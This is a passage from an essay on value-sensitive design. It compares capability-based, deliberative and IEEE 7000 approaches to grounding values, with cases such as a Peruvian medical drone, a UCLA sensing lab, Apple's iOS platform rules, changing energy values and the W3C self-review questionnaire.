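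Jacobs and Huldtgren favor this level mainly because people who disagree about theory often agree there. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept that researchers must respect their subjects' autonomy, though for different reasons. This suits design teams, whose members come from several disciplines and must decide together. Jacobs and Huldtgren also require that the theory explain what morality is for, give grounds for ranking values, and be simple enough for non-ethicists. Besides the medical principles, they suggest the capability approach and Martin Peterson's geometric account, which judges a case by how close it is to model cases for each of five principles.

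They acknowledge the usual criticism that people weigh the same principles very differently. This criticism is serious here because a team mostly needs help when two principles conflict, and that is when the utilitarian and the Kantian, who agree on the list of principles, are likely to disagree again. A mid-level theory is useful because it gives the team a shared vocabulary and requires it to give reasons, but Manders-Huits asked for a justification of the trade-off itself.

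### What people are able to do and be

Two years later, Jacobs (2020) chose one of these theories and built a method on it in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies*. The paper starts from the economist Amartya Sen's criticism of measuring welfare by national income. Sen argues that what matters is what people are really able to do and be. He calls these real opportunities, such as being able to travel, capabilities. He calls what people do with them, such as travelling, functionings.

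Owning something does not guarantee the capability it is supposed to bring. Jacobs imagines a woman who buys a fitness tracker. She is healthy enough to run and has a park nearby, but women cannot safely go out alone in her neighbourhood, so the tracker does little for her health. Capability theorists call such circumstances conversion factors, which can be personal, social or environmental.

Sen left open which capabilities matter. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum listed ten to which she thinks every human being is entitled:

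- a life of normal length
- good health
- bodily integrity
- the use of the senses, imagination and thought
- emotions and attachments
- practical reason, the ability to plan one's own life
- respectful relationships with others
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

A dignified life requires at least a threshold level of each capability on Nussbaum's list. Jacobs uses these thresholds to detect injustice in designs. Her example is a town hall with two steps and a high doorsill. People in wheelchairs cannot get in, which excludes them from decisions that govern their lives. A survey of the town might well miss this, since most residents climb the steps without noticing them. Even a unanimous vote for the steps would not make the design just. In this kind of case, Nussbaum's list provides the ethical standard that Manders-Huits asked for.

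Conflicts between values are harder to resolve. Jacobs considers an imaginary chatbot that offers therapy for depression and anxiety. Good relationships require confidential conversations, which suggests encrypting the messages so that only the user can read them. But health requires professionals to step in during a crisis, which suggests letting them monitor the messages. Nussbaum says that none of the ten capabilities can make up for the lack of another, and that when a society cannot secure them all, what to do next is "a purely practical question".

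Jacobs looks for designs that avoid the choice. The chatbot could encrypt everything but have a red panic button that calls a professional, ask for an emergency contact, or test users at the start and refer severe cases to a person. She would try such prototypes on users to see which works best. These ideas are sensible, but a panic button helps only people who are well enough to press it, and someone whose condition worsens after the first test would still be alone with the chatbot. The team would still face the moral question of how many such people it may fail in order to keep everyone else's conversations private.

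Critics also find Nussbaum's list paternalistic, because a philosopher wrote it for people who never voted on it. Jacobs replies that Nussbaum kept the ten items abstract so that citizens could fill in the details, and that Nussbaum considers the list open to revision. Jacobs adopts a strategy from Rutger Claassen, who wants philosophers to study what people value and let the results influence their theories, but keep the right to disagree. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit did something similar when they based in-depth interviews on Nussbaum's list and then changed the list in response.

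### Fair deliberation

Alessandra Cenci and Dylan Cawthorne, a philosopher and a drone engineer at the University of Southern Denmark, agree that value-sensitive design lacks a moral foundation but think that Jacobs's kind of theory makes the problem worse. In their view, values are legitimate only if the people affected have chosen them together, so the foundation should be a fair procedure for choosing them.

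Cenci and Cawthorne also draw on Sen, who describes three children quarrelling over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Each has a good claim, and Sen doubts that any theory can show two of them to be wrong. They infer that a theorist who ranks values for other people will often impose one reasonable answer where there are several. They propose bringing as many interested parties as possible into small, face-to-face workshops, where people have to give reasons and listen to each other's. They distinguish these workshops from opinion polls, which add up preferences that nobody has had to defend.

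Yetim objects that value-sensitive design has no explicit method for choosing stakeholders legitimately or justifying trade-offs. He argues from discourse ethics, which holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it in free discussion.

A procedure also needs moral commitments, because somebody has to decide whom to invite, stop the powerful from dominating, and rule that threats do not count as reasons. Cenci and Cawthorne defend their procedure by appeal to autonomy, freedom and self-determination, which they do not ask participants to approve. They rely on a shorter list than Nussbaum's, and it mostly concerns how people should treat each other while deciding.

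### A drone engine judged both ways

Cenci and Cawthorne's own case shows where the two methods differ. The humanitarian organisation WeRobotics flew a cargo drone between the city of Pucallpa, in Peru's Amazon, and the remote village of Masisea, carrying medical supplies and blood samples. A diagnosis could take as long as 28 hours when boats made the trip, but would take only a few with the drone. Cenci and Cawthorne considered replacing the electric motors with a combustion engine, which would make the drone about twice as fast. It would also pollute more, though still much less than the boats.

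WeRobotics wanted both health and sustainability, so its values alone were not enough to choose an engine. Cenci and Cawthorne had to rank health first, which led them to choose the combustion engine. They present this as an example of the problem, because value-sensitive design gave them no basis for that ranking.

A team using Jacobs's method would begin with the capabilities at stake, which are the patients' health and the boat operators' control over their material circumstances. Then it would look at conversion factors. A faster flight does not help a patient if the laboratory is closed when the sample lands, or if the village has no medicine to treat what the test finds. Finally, the team would ask whether the electric drone already brings patients up to the threshold for health. If doctors can treat the common illnesses as well after three hours as after two, justice does not require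 the faster engine and the team can keep the cleaner one. If some patients would die in the extra hour, the team needs the faster engine. In either case, it would have to help the boat operators, perhaps by training them to control and repair the drones.

Under the procedural approach, the discussion might not start with the engine. Villagers, patients, nurses, boat operators, officials and WeRobotics would meet, and somebody might ask why the village was getting a drone when it needed a road, a possibility Cenci and Cawthorne raise themselves. WeRobotics had adapted a standard model made in the United States, which Cenci and Cawthorne take as confirmation that local people had no voice in its design. The participants might agree to use electric drones for urgent samples and boats for the rest, an option they would miss if they only compared engines.

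Relying on stakeholders' values could also leave some people unprotected. Cenci and Cawthorne imagine a place where 80% of people depend on the boats for their living, and conclude that a drone service there could hardly go ahead. The other 20% might include the patients whose diagnoses come too late. They may be too ill to attend a workshop, and their neighbours may have sincere reasons for outvoting them. Jacobs's thresholds would protect these patients whether or not they attended.

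The methods overlap a good deal in practice, since Jacobs also wants stakeholders to discuss and specify the capabilities. Cenci and Cawthorne overstate the difference when they treat Nussbaum's list as complete and closed. There is still disagreement about who makes the final decision. Cenci and Cawthorne leave it to the deliberation, while Claassen's investigator may listen to a whole village and conclude that it is mistaken. The thresholds seem the better guide when a decision endangers someone's life or health, and deliberation when there are several acceptable futures, as with the road and the drone.

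### IEEE 7000 and three questions for engineers

An engineering firm is unlikely to hire a philosopher to choose between Sen's and Nussbaum's theories. In 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that publishes technical standards, issued a more practical option, IEEE 7000, which the International Organization for Standardization adopted a year later. The standard describes how a firm can elicit ethical values, prioritize them and trace them through to system requirements, but does not set a required level of privacy or fairness.

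Under the standard, engineers use several ethical theories rather than one to find values. The approach comes largely from value-based engineering, a method that Sarah Spiekermann developed at the Vienna University of Economics and Business. Engineers first list the benefits and harms that would follow if many people used the product, as a utilitarian would. Then they consider how long-term use might change people's characters, a concern of virtue ethics. Last, they apply deontology, the ethics of duty, by identifying principles they consider universally important that the product would support or violate.

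Spiekermann and Kathrin Bednar tested the three questions on 71 master's students in information systems, whose average age was about 24. Twenty-four of them analysed a smart teddy bear and twelve an app for bicycle couriers, both fictitious. The other 35 worked in pairs on a real start-up's telemedicine platform. All began with a product roadmap, in which firms plan future features based on technical trends and what competitors are doing. After about six hours of teaching on the three theories, they analysed the same product again using the three questions.

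*Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* reports that students wrote down 1,471 ideas in response to the ethical questions, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The researchers distinguished instrumental values, such as ease of use, from intrinsic values, which are good in themselves, such as health.

| Theory | What students looked for | Ideas | Most common kind |
|---|---|---|---|
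| Utilitarianism | Consequences of widespread use | 583 | Instrumental values (47.3%) |
| Virtue ethics | Effects on people's character | 386 | Virtues (66.3%) |
| Deontology | Effects on the student's own universal principles | 295 | Intrinsic values (56.9%) |

The question about character seems to have raised the most issues that engineers would otherwise overlook. It prompted 44 of the 47 virtues the students named. Some worried, for example, that a child with a constant digital companion might become less courageous. Without being given a list, the students also identified nearly all of the eleven values that recur in 84 published guidelines on AI ethics, as well as many that the guidelines leave out.

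Other results were less encouraging. When asked about universal principles, more than half of the students in each group named privacy, which suggests that many were repeating what they had read in the news. About half of all the ideas concerned the good of individuals, and only about a tenth concerned social values. Even with three ethical theories, the students raised just one environmental value, environmental protection, and nobody raised it for the telemedicine platform, for instance by mentioning electronic waste.

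In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) compared these analyses with the roadmaps. The ethical questions led to more than three times as many ideas about values, and to more original ones, and the students anticipated harms to a wider range of people. But the roadmap instructions asked for product characteristics and technical capabilities, while the ethical task asked for values, so it is unsurprising that the ethical task produced more of them. The students also did the ethical task after the roadmap, when they knew the product better, although the researchers tried to correct for this by leaving out ideas that a student repeated.

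A fairer test would compare the three questions with the founders' ordinary stakeholder analysis, or with three questions that ask for values but mention no theory. The researchers note that experienced engineers might respond differently from students, and that the study left out Confucian, Buddhist and other traditions. The number of ideas also doesn't measure their quality. The students did not have to interview anybody, so they were guessing what a courier or a patient would care about.

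The study therefore supports using moral philosophy to help engineers notice values, whereas Manders-Huits wanted it to help them judge those values as well. If the utilitarian question yields "efficiency" and the question about duty yields "equality", the engineers have two values that may conflict and three theories that would resolve the conflict differently.

### Who chooses the theory

Critics who think value-sensitive design needs an ethical theory disagree about which one. Jacobs chose Nussbaum's theory, Cenci and Cawthorne chose Sen's, and Yetim chose discourse ethics. Wessel Reijers and Bert Gordijn, in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design* (2019), would replace the notion of value and start from virtues. A defender of the founders can fairly object that requiring a theory shifts the disagreement from values to theories, and that fewer stakeholders can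 follow a disagreement about theories.

Jacobs and Huldtgren let each team choose its own ethical theory, a freedom which teams could abuse. A scooter company that wants to sell speed could adopt a theory that gives great weight to riders' autonomy, then describe its product as ethically grounded. Jacobs and Huldtgren expect teams to justify their choice from the ethical literature, but that literature is so large that a team could find a respectable defence of most positions in it.

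Applying a theory can also silence people. If a boat operator in Masisea says that the drone will ruin him and the team records this as a shortfall in "control over one's material environment", he may no longer recognise his own complaint and cannot easily dispute the classification. This supports the founders' decision to let each project choose its own theory. Hendry and colleagues distinguish their formative framework from a prescriptive one, but think both kinds are valuable and might complement each other.

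But without a theory, some people may still go unheard. The wheelchair users outside the town hall may be too few to affect a survey, and a theory of what every citizen is entitled to gives them an argument that does not depend on their numbers. A team without a theory will still have to settle conflicts, and will probably follow its own assumptions or its client's. Disagreement among philosophers also does not justify treating all views as equal, because people can be surer that a public building should admit wheelchair users than they are of any theory that explains why.

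Perhaps a team can therefore examine stakeholders' values without adopting a complete ethical theory. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* describes an approach that "critically scrutinizes stakeholder values for their moral acceptability" and draws on philosophy, engineering and social science. This works for clear cases such as the town hall. For the scooter's brake or the drone's engine, where decent people weigh the same harms differently, the team has to state the principle it used and let the people affected challenge it. Before deciding what to fly in Masisea, WeRobotics could have told the villagers how quickly it thought a patient should get a diagnosis, and why, and how many boat operators it expected to lose work.

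## Whether intended values survive in companies and in use

Stating a value does not oblige anyone to build for it, and a team that does build for it may get results it did not want. WeRobotics, for example, might still have bought the cheapest drone after explaining all this to the villagers. Evaluating value-sensitive design therefore means checking whether it changes what designers discuss, what they build, and what happens to the people affected. A team can discuss privacy every week and still release a calendar that displays everything, and good privacy settings protect few people if most users never find them.

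### Seventeen projects in twenty years

Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, examined how researchers had used the method by searching four online libraries and a website run by the founders' laboratory for work published from 1996 to 2016. They found 229 publications and could read 219. Almost half of these, 106, used none of the method's three investigations (conceptual, empirical and technical). Another 63 only analysed values, 22 dealt with particular techniques, and 11 proposed extending the method. In the remaining 17, researchers had used all three investigations to develop a technology.

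| What the researchers reported | Projects (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Technical features to support the values | 17 |
| Empirical methods in enough detail to repeat them | 11 |
| Possible harms and benefits | 9 |
| Possible conflicts between values | 7 |
| Demographic details of participating stakeholders | 7 |
| Repeated investigations | 4 |
| A specific method for identifying stakeholders | 3 |
| A structured method for dealing with conflicts | 1 |

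Every project got as far as technical features meant to support its values, and eleven took theirs from existing technology. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how many of these features an ordinary design team would have included anyway.

Sixteen of the 17 projects began with the conceptual investigation, and seven then moved to technical work before studying any people. Whatever the founders intended, Le Dantec and colleagues therefore fairly described common practice when they complained that teams name values before meeting anybody.

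Only four projects, including the browser cookie project, GoBraille and CodeCOOP, reported going back and forth between investigations. Winkler and Spiekermann find this alarming because they regard such repetition as what holds the method together. Someone who learns about the method from these three examples will think people usually carry it out better than they do.

The figures reflect what researchers reported, and a team may have revised its work without mentioning it in a short conference paper. Companies also publish little about their design work. The review doesn't count how many projects led to products that people kept using, and it ends with a call for practices that researchers have evaluated by their long-term effects. Another review, *Values in Design Methodologies for AI*, examined the methodologies that practitioners follow and found only limited application of value-sensitive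 design, despite some recent steps to close the gap.

The founders accept that evaluation is an unsolved problem. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) reports the conclusions of 41 researchers who met in Leiden to plan the method's next decade. In the part on evaluation, Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas recall that many people once claimed designers could not deal with values explicitly, so a working prototype such as the cookie sidebar counted as a success. They think researchers should now ask how to deal with values well and "what are the impacts?"

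Friedman and Vermaas want a collection of failed projects as well as successful ones. Failures are hard to interpret, because the fault may lie with the method, an unskilful designer or a badly chosen project. They also suggest ways to test the method as a whole. The most informative test would be to check whether stakeholders find its results more acceptable than those of a standard design process, since this involves a comparison. Using the method where a standard process has already failed would be less informative, because the second team could learn from the first team's mistakes. Another of their suggestions, convincing particular audiences that the method works, would show only that it is persuasive.

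### A laboratory that welcomed the discussion

Some of the best evidence on how values enter design work comes from Katie Shilton, who joined a laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, to promote them. The laboratory developed software that used mobile phones as sensors. One application recorded people's location every thirty seconds to estimate their carbon footprint and exposure to air pollution. *Technology Development with an Agenda* (Shilton, 2010) draws on two years of observation, usually at least ten hours a week, and interviews with 27 members of the design team.

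Shilton and her colleagues wanted users to control their own data, keep reviewing what they shared, and understand what it revealed about them. They also wanted designers to collect no more data than they needed. Most of the designers were sympathetic, but they were under pressure to publish quickly, and thinking about surveillance slowed them down.

Shilton's *Finding Values Levers* defines "values levers" as practices that open conversations about social values and help a team agree to treat them as design criteria. One such lever was self-testing, which designers in the laboratory already did routinely to find faults in their software. A student who carried a tracking phone for a colleague's study was teased for staying at home all week and began to feel watched. Another developer had shown little interest in privacy until a trial of a health application, when just reading the survey questions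 changed the developer's mind.

Statisticians had a similar effect. The computer science students concentrated on algorithms and storage and often gave vague answers when Shilton asked who was responsible for the data. The statisticians cared about the data and came to the weekly meetings, where their questions led to discussions of who should see it and how to keep it safe. Well-funded projects had larger teams and regular meetings, while two or three people working without a budget tended to plan by email and raised fewer ethical concerns.

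The university's ethics board, which has to approve research on human subjects, was less successful at starting such discussions. Students saw its requirements as paperwork and left much of the writing to an administrator. One student lost all respect for the board when it approved what the student considered the laboratory's most invasive project and objected only to a form being stored outside a locked cabinet.

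The laboratory did change some of its practices. Students who wanted phones for a study had to write consent forms and consider letting participants check and delete their data. Engineers also began building a Personal Data Vault, where people could store their data and decide what to pon on, instead of having their phones send it directly to the laboratory. Shilton's study shows that discussion affected what engineers built, but the vault was still unfinished when she wrote, so the study does not show whether users ended up with more control.

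Shilton was also assessing the success of her own work, in a laboratory whose leaders already cared about privacy. Her own values came under pressure, and she once surprised herself by suggesting that a health project track people continuously instead of recording only selected locations. She thinks such compromises can help an advocate seem less like a nag, but she recommends outside supervisors to keep the compromises from going too far.

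Even consulting users can weaken a value. In *Blended, not Bossy*, Shilton and Anderson describe focus groups on an application that recorded cyclists' routes, including where they lived and worked. Few of the cyclists mentioned privacy, and some developers took this as proof that users did not care about it. But the prototypes showed only the screens and gave no hint that somebody could steal or sell the stored data. If nobody on the team had noticed this, the team might have accepted the developers' conclusion.

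An advocate can also affect details that look technical. On a project to develop home blood tests, values researchers asked engineers about the scale on which the software would display vitamin levels, because the same deficiency looks smaller on a wider scale. They then began testing different displays for users' trust as well as understanding. Shilton and Anderson nevertheless call the advocate's role "expensive and privileged" and warn that advocates may limit discussion to values they already favour.

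### Outside the laboratory

Zimmer and Manders-Huits each tried similar work with developers of systems for commercial or public use, and both failed. Zimmer's attempt concerned technology that lets cars warn one another of hazards, which seven large car makers were developing with the US Department of Transportation. The cars would send messages ten times a second, potentially including their location, speed and an identifier, which could let someone reconstruct a driver's movements.

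Zimmer met project managers and engineers, read their technical papers and told them what he had found. Some replied that encryption already protected privacy, although encrypting a message does not stop its authorised recipients from tracking the sender. Others dismissed the threat. The developers rejected some encryption methods that would have protected drivers better, apparently because they were costly and inefficient. Working groups cancelled privacy workshops, and staff changes and legal worries made it hard to keep working with sympathetic designers.

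Manders-Huits started from a stronger position, because the developers of a Dutch system for sharing profiles of internet users between organisations had invited a team of ethicists to join them. She attended design meetings and looked for points where the design could protect privacy, but the ethicists found it difficult to turn their principles into specifications engineers could build to. New managers then arrived who cared less about the ethical work, and they dropped it to get the project back on schedule.

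Manders-Huits and Zimmer point out that the best-known successes, including the cookie project, took place in universities, where the whole team shared the aim. That setting explains a good deal, but support from the people in charge seems to matter more. Shilton had the support of her laboratory's directors throughout. Manders-Huits also worked inside the team, but lost her influence when the management changed. With so few cases, this is only a plausible explanation, and a firm whose managers care about privacy would be a good place to test it.

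Manders-Huits and Zimmer want the values advocate to lead by educating the team and arguing strongly for certain choices. They think an advocate who only advises is too easy to ignore, and one who gives orders is likely to provoke resistance. But this kind of leadership would not have saved the Dutch project unless it had included some say over the schedule.

The method has the same gap. In the account of the Leiden workshop, Borning and four co-authors write that work on value-sensitive design has "not directly addressed the issue of power". They say many projects assume that the organisation's policies and the law will support doing the right thing. They add that researchers also have power, since researchers decide whom to hear and what counts as a finding.

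Employees sometimes find ways to promote values despite lacking formal power. For *Values by Design Imaginaries*, Wong (2020) interviewed user-experience professionals, who study users and design interfaces, at large technology companies, and observed meetings about technology and values in the San Francisco Bay Area. These professionals considered values in their ordinary work, but they also tried to change their companies by seeking more time and room for work on values, encouraging colleagues in other jobs to consider the people affected, and trying to influence company strategy.

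Wong calls some of their tactics "soft resistance" because they redirected existing practices while appearing to be business as usual. An employee might, for example, express a concern through the company's own metrics, recruit a wider range of people for user research, or present findings in a way that makes a harm harder to overlook. This is probably safer than open opposition, but a concern expressed as a metric may be taken seriously only while the numbers support it. If the argument for privacy is that worried customers leave, it fails when a survey finds that they stay.

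Wong looked for people who already considered values part of their job, so the study cannot show how common such people are. It documents what they did inside their companies better than what became of the products. Work on values also depends on volunteers, and a company can lose that work when they tire of it or leave.

Provoking people to reflect can go wrong too. Wong designed fictional products that threatened privacy in different ways, and they started discussions in a laboratory. But when Wong shared such designs elsewhere, some viewers did not recognise them as criticism, so someone might adopt the ideas for the purposes Wong meant to criticise.

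Noticing a problem does not necessarily change anyone's judgement. In Bednar's comparison of ethical questions with product roadmaps, the participants remained optimistic about the products and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written themselves. A company that counted the concerns its engineers raised could therefore easily overestimate how much their views had changed.

### When another firm controls the platform

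In *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems*, Mattis Jacobs, Christian Kurtz and colleagues (2021) argue that even if the managers and engineers of a small software firm all agree on a value, they may be unable to build for it because their product depends on a larger company's technology. (Mattis Jacobs is not Naomi Jacobs, who proposed capability sensitive design.) They define power as the ability to get a design decision made even when others resist it.

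Their main example is iOS, Apple's operating system for the iPhone. Apple provides the programming interfaces through which apps get data and services from the phone, writes the guidelines, and decides which apps to admit to its store. Other firms have to design their apps within these limits. Apple can block a design in advance by providing no interface for it, or remove the app once it is finished.

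Suppose a firm makes an app that lists every device on a home network so that customers can spot a stranger's device. The customers want security but do not want the firm to learn what they own, so the firm keeps the list on the customer's phone. The app makes the list by reading MAC addresses, the numbers that identify devices on a network.

Other developers had been misusing the same information. They looked up the addresses in public databases of device locations to work out roughly where a phone was, even if its owner had refused to share its location. In 2017, with iOS 11, Apple stopped apps from reading the addresses. This protected people from the tracking, but it also disabled apps that had used the addresses for network services. In the imagined case, the firm would lose its carefully designed product, and interviewing its customers again would not restore it.

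Apple has made other choices that developers had to accept. In iOS 13 it added an option for people to decide each time whether an app could know their location, and it later required apps to ask permission before tracking users. Both changes arguably gave people more control over their data. Jacobs and colleagues recognise this, and borrow the phrase "trickledown privacy" from Shilton and Daniel Greene for the way a platform's rules can impose a standard on thousands of apps. Value-sensitive design could therefore affect far more people if Apple's designers used it than if one app's designers did.

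Jacobs and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a meaningful use of the method is almost impossible for developers who depend on such a platform. They admit that a developer can always collect less data than Apple permits, and a team that cares about calmness can still send fewer notifications. Developers lose the most when a value requires access that the platform denies, or when they understand a value differently from the platform's owner.

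Spreading power among more people creates other difficulties. Jacobs and colleagues compare iOS with blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that many computers maintain without a central owner. When an attacker took about $55 million from a fund on the Ethereum blockchain, Ethereum's core developers wrote an update that cancelled the theft. They put restoring people's trust ahead of the principle that nobody can alter the record.

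The developers could not impose this choice, because the people who ran the network's computers had to install the update. Most did, but a minority refused and kept running the old version as a separate system, Ethereum Classic. In another dispute, several exchanges stopped trading the currency Bitcoin SV, which reduced its price and made it harder to use. A design team working in such a system would have to persuade developers, computer operators and exchanges, any of whom could obstruct its plans after the design was finished.

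Jacobs and colleagues consider several remedies for firms that depend on others. A firm can choose a platform that suits its values, but it may have few alternatives if it wants many customers. Developers can campaign together, which has sometimes worked, but one design project can't organize this alone. Jacobs and colleagues therefore look to regulation, including the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote and was adopted in 2022. They suggest that the more a platform controls how other firms deal with values, the stricter its own obligations should be. This sensibly matches responsibility to power, but it makes the success of a design method depend partly on competition law.

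None of their examples is about a team that tried to use value-sensitive design and had to give up. The examples show how a platform can prevent a value from reaching a product, but not how often this happens.

### Values that change while a system is in use

Even a company that owns its whole system cannot control what people will care about in thirty years. An adaptive AI system may drift from its designers' values, but people's values can also change, so a power station can work exactly as its designers intended and still end up serving the wrong ones. Klenk's objection that intentions belong to the past was about which values an artefact embodies. Van de Poel has also examined the practical problem of designing for values that may change, and distinguishes five kinds of change. The table gives an example of each from energy systems.

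| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Engineers who designed coal-fired power stations in the 1950s would hardly have listed sustainability, which became a common aim of policy decades later |
| An existing value becomes relevant to a technology | Privacy mattered little for electricity meters until they could record a household's use throughout the day |
| A value becomes more or less important than others | When Russia cut gas deliveries in 2022, Germany brought coal-fired power stations back from reserve to secure its supply |
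| People understand a value differently | Worries about sustainable energy once centred on running out of fuel, and later on damage to the climate |
| People derive different norms or requirements from a value | In 2019 the United Kingdom replaced its target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 80% by 2050 with a target of net zero |

It helps to know which kind of change has occurred. Coal is plentiful, so it seems fairly sustainable to people worried about running out of fuel, but very unsustainable to those worried about the climate. An engineer who thought people had merely begun to care more about sustainability might respond by burning coal more efficiently, overlooking that their concern had shifted from fuel supply to climate. A stricter emissions target, by contrast, may require only better equipment, unless it is too strict for any equipment to meet.

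Whether these are changes in values depends on how "value" is defined. If a value is what people consider important, the value of protecting the climate grew as more people came to care about it. If a value is what there is good reason to care about, the reason to protect the climate already existed when the coal stations were being built, and people discovered it later. On this second definition, some apparent changes in values are corrections, and others may be mistakes that designers should resist.

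Van de Poel proposes making systems adaptable, flexible or robust. People can alter an adaptable system later, use a flexible one in different ways without altering it, and rely on a robust one to serve their values well enough even if those values change. All three have drawbacks, and electricity meters are a good example. In 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make smart meters compulsory, largely because detailed readings can reveal when people are at home and what they are doing.

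An adaptable meter might let the network company update its software remotely, so that the meter could send readings less often if people became more worried about privacy. But attackers could also exploit this connection, and the company could just as easily use it to collect more data. The household would depend on the company much as an app developer depends on Apple.

With a flexible meter, each household could choose how often to send readings. The Dutch eventually did something similar when they revised the law to let people refuse the meter or stop it from transmitting. Letting households choose accommodates people who disagree, but they have to understand the options, and many will keep the default setting. The network company also cannot rely on detailed readings for planning, because households may withdraw them.

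Designers can make a system robust only against the changes they have thought of. A meter designed to be robust against changing views on privacy could calculate the bill itself and send only the total. This would protect people who care about privacy and still serve those who do not. However, it would provide little information for matching electricity use to the supply of wind and solar power, so it would be a hindrance if sustainability became more urgent.

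Preparing for change is more expensive with larger equipment. Power stations can run for forty years or more, and building a gas-fired one that could later burn hydrogen costs extra at the start. Customers pay that extra cost even if the conversion never happens. Someone also has to decide which possible future changes are worth the money, which requires a judgement about present values.

Adaptability can also be undesirable. A future government, perhaps with the support of most voters, might want to use meter readings to find out who is at home. A design that made this easy would be adapting to what people then considered important. Designers who think there will still be good reason to protect the minority should make that protection hard to remove, even if their successors may find it a nuisance.

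Van de Poel's argument for these features is conceptual. Testing it would require following comparable systems for decades to see whether owners adapted the adaptable ones or left them alone because that was cheaper.

### Thirteen questions for web standards

Standards affect many products at once and can last a long time, so the people who write them face problems of power and change. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops technical web standards that browser makers and website builders rely on. The 23 November version of W3C's *Self-Review Questionnaire* (2026) has thirteen questions for people who write, review or implement specifications of new web technologies.

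Several questions are about people whom authors might otherwise forget. They cover who cannot use a feature, whether people can choose not to use it, how it might affect marginalised groups, and whether it could encourage compulsive use. Others concern misuse, surveillance, the natural environment, and the power dynamics in implementations of the specification. A question about points of centralisation might lead an author to notice that a feature would give one company the kind of control Apple has over apps. One about a feature's expected lifetime can prompt authors to think about value change.

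The introduction states that the document is not a checklist and that authors should not use it as acceptance criteria. The consortium's Technical Architecture Group endorses it, but the consortium itself and its members do not. Because nobody has to fill it in to get approval, it may avoid what happened to the ethics board's forms in Shilton's laboratory. But an author in a hurry can ignore its thirteen optional questions, and Zimmer's car makers, who cancelled workshops on privacy, could easily have done the same.

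The questionnaire is unusual in asking about results as well as intentions. It asks authors to consider what they would measure to find out a technology's impact, and what they would change if the impact were bad. In its example, a local government that builds separate cycle lanes should expect more cycling and fewer collisions. The government can check both, provided that it watches how officials classify the accidents. The questionnaire also cautions that collecting data can itself put people at risk.

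The effects of a web standard are hard to measure. Suppose an author removes an identifier from a specification after considering the questionnaire's question about surveillance. A record of the change and the reason for it would be good evidence that the questionnaire had affected the design. To find out whether the change protected anybody, researchers would also have to check whether browser makers followed the specification and whether websites found another way to track the same people.
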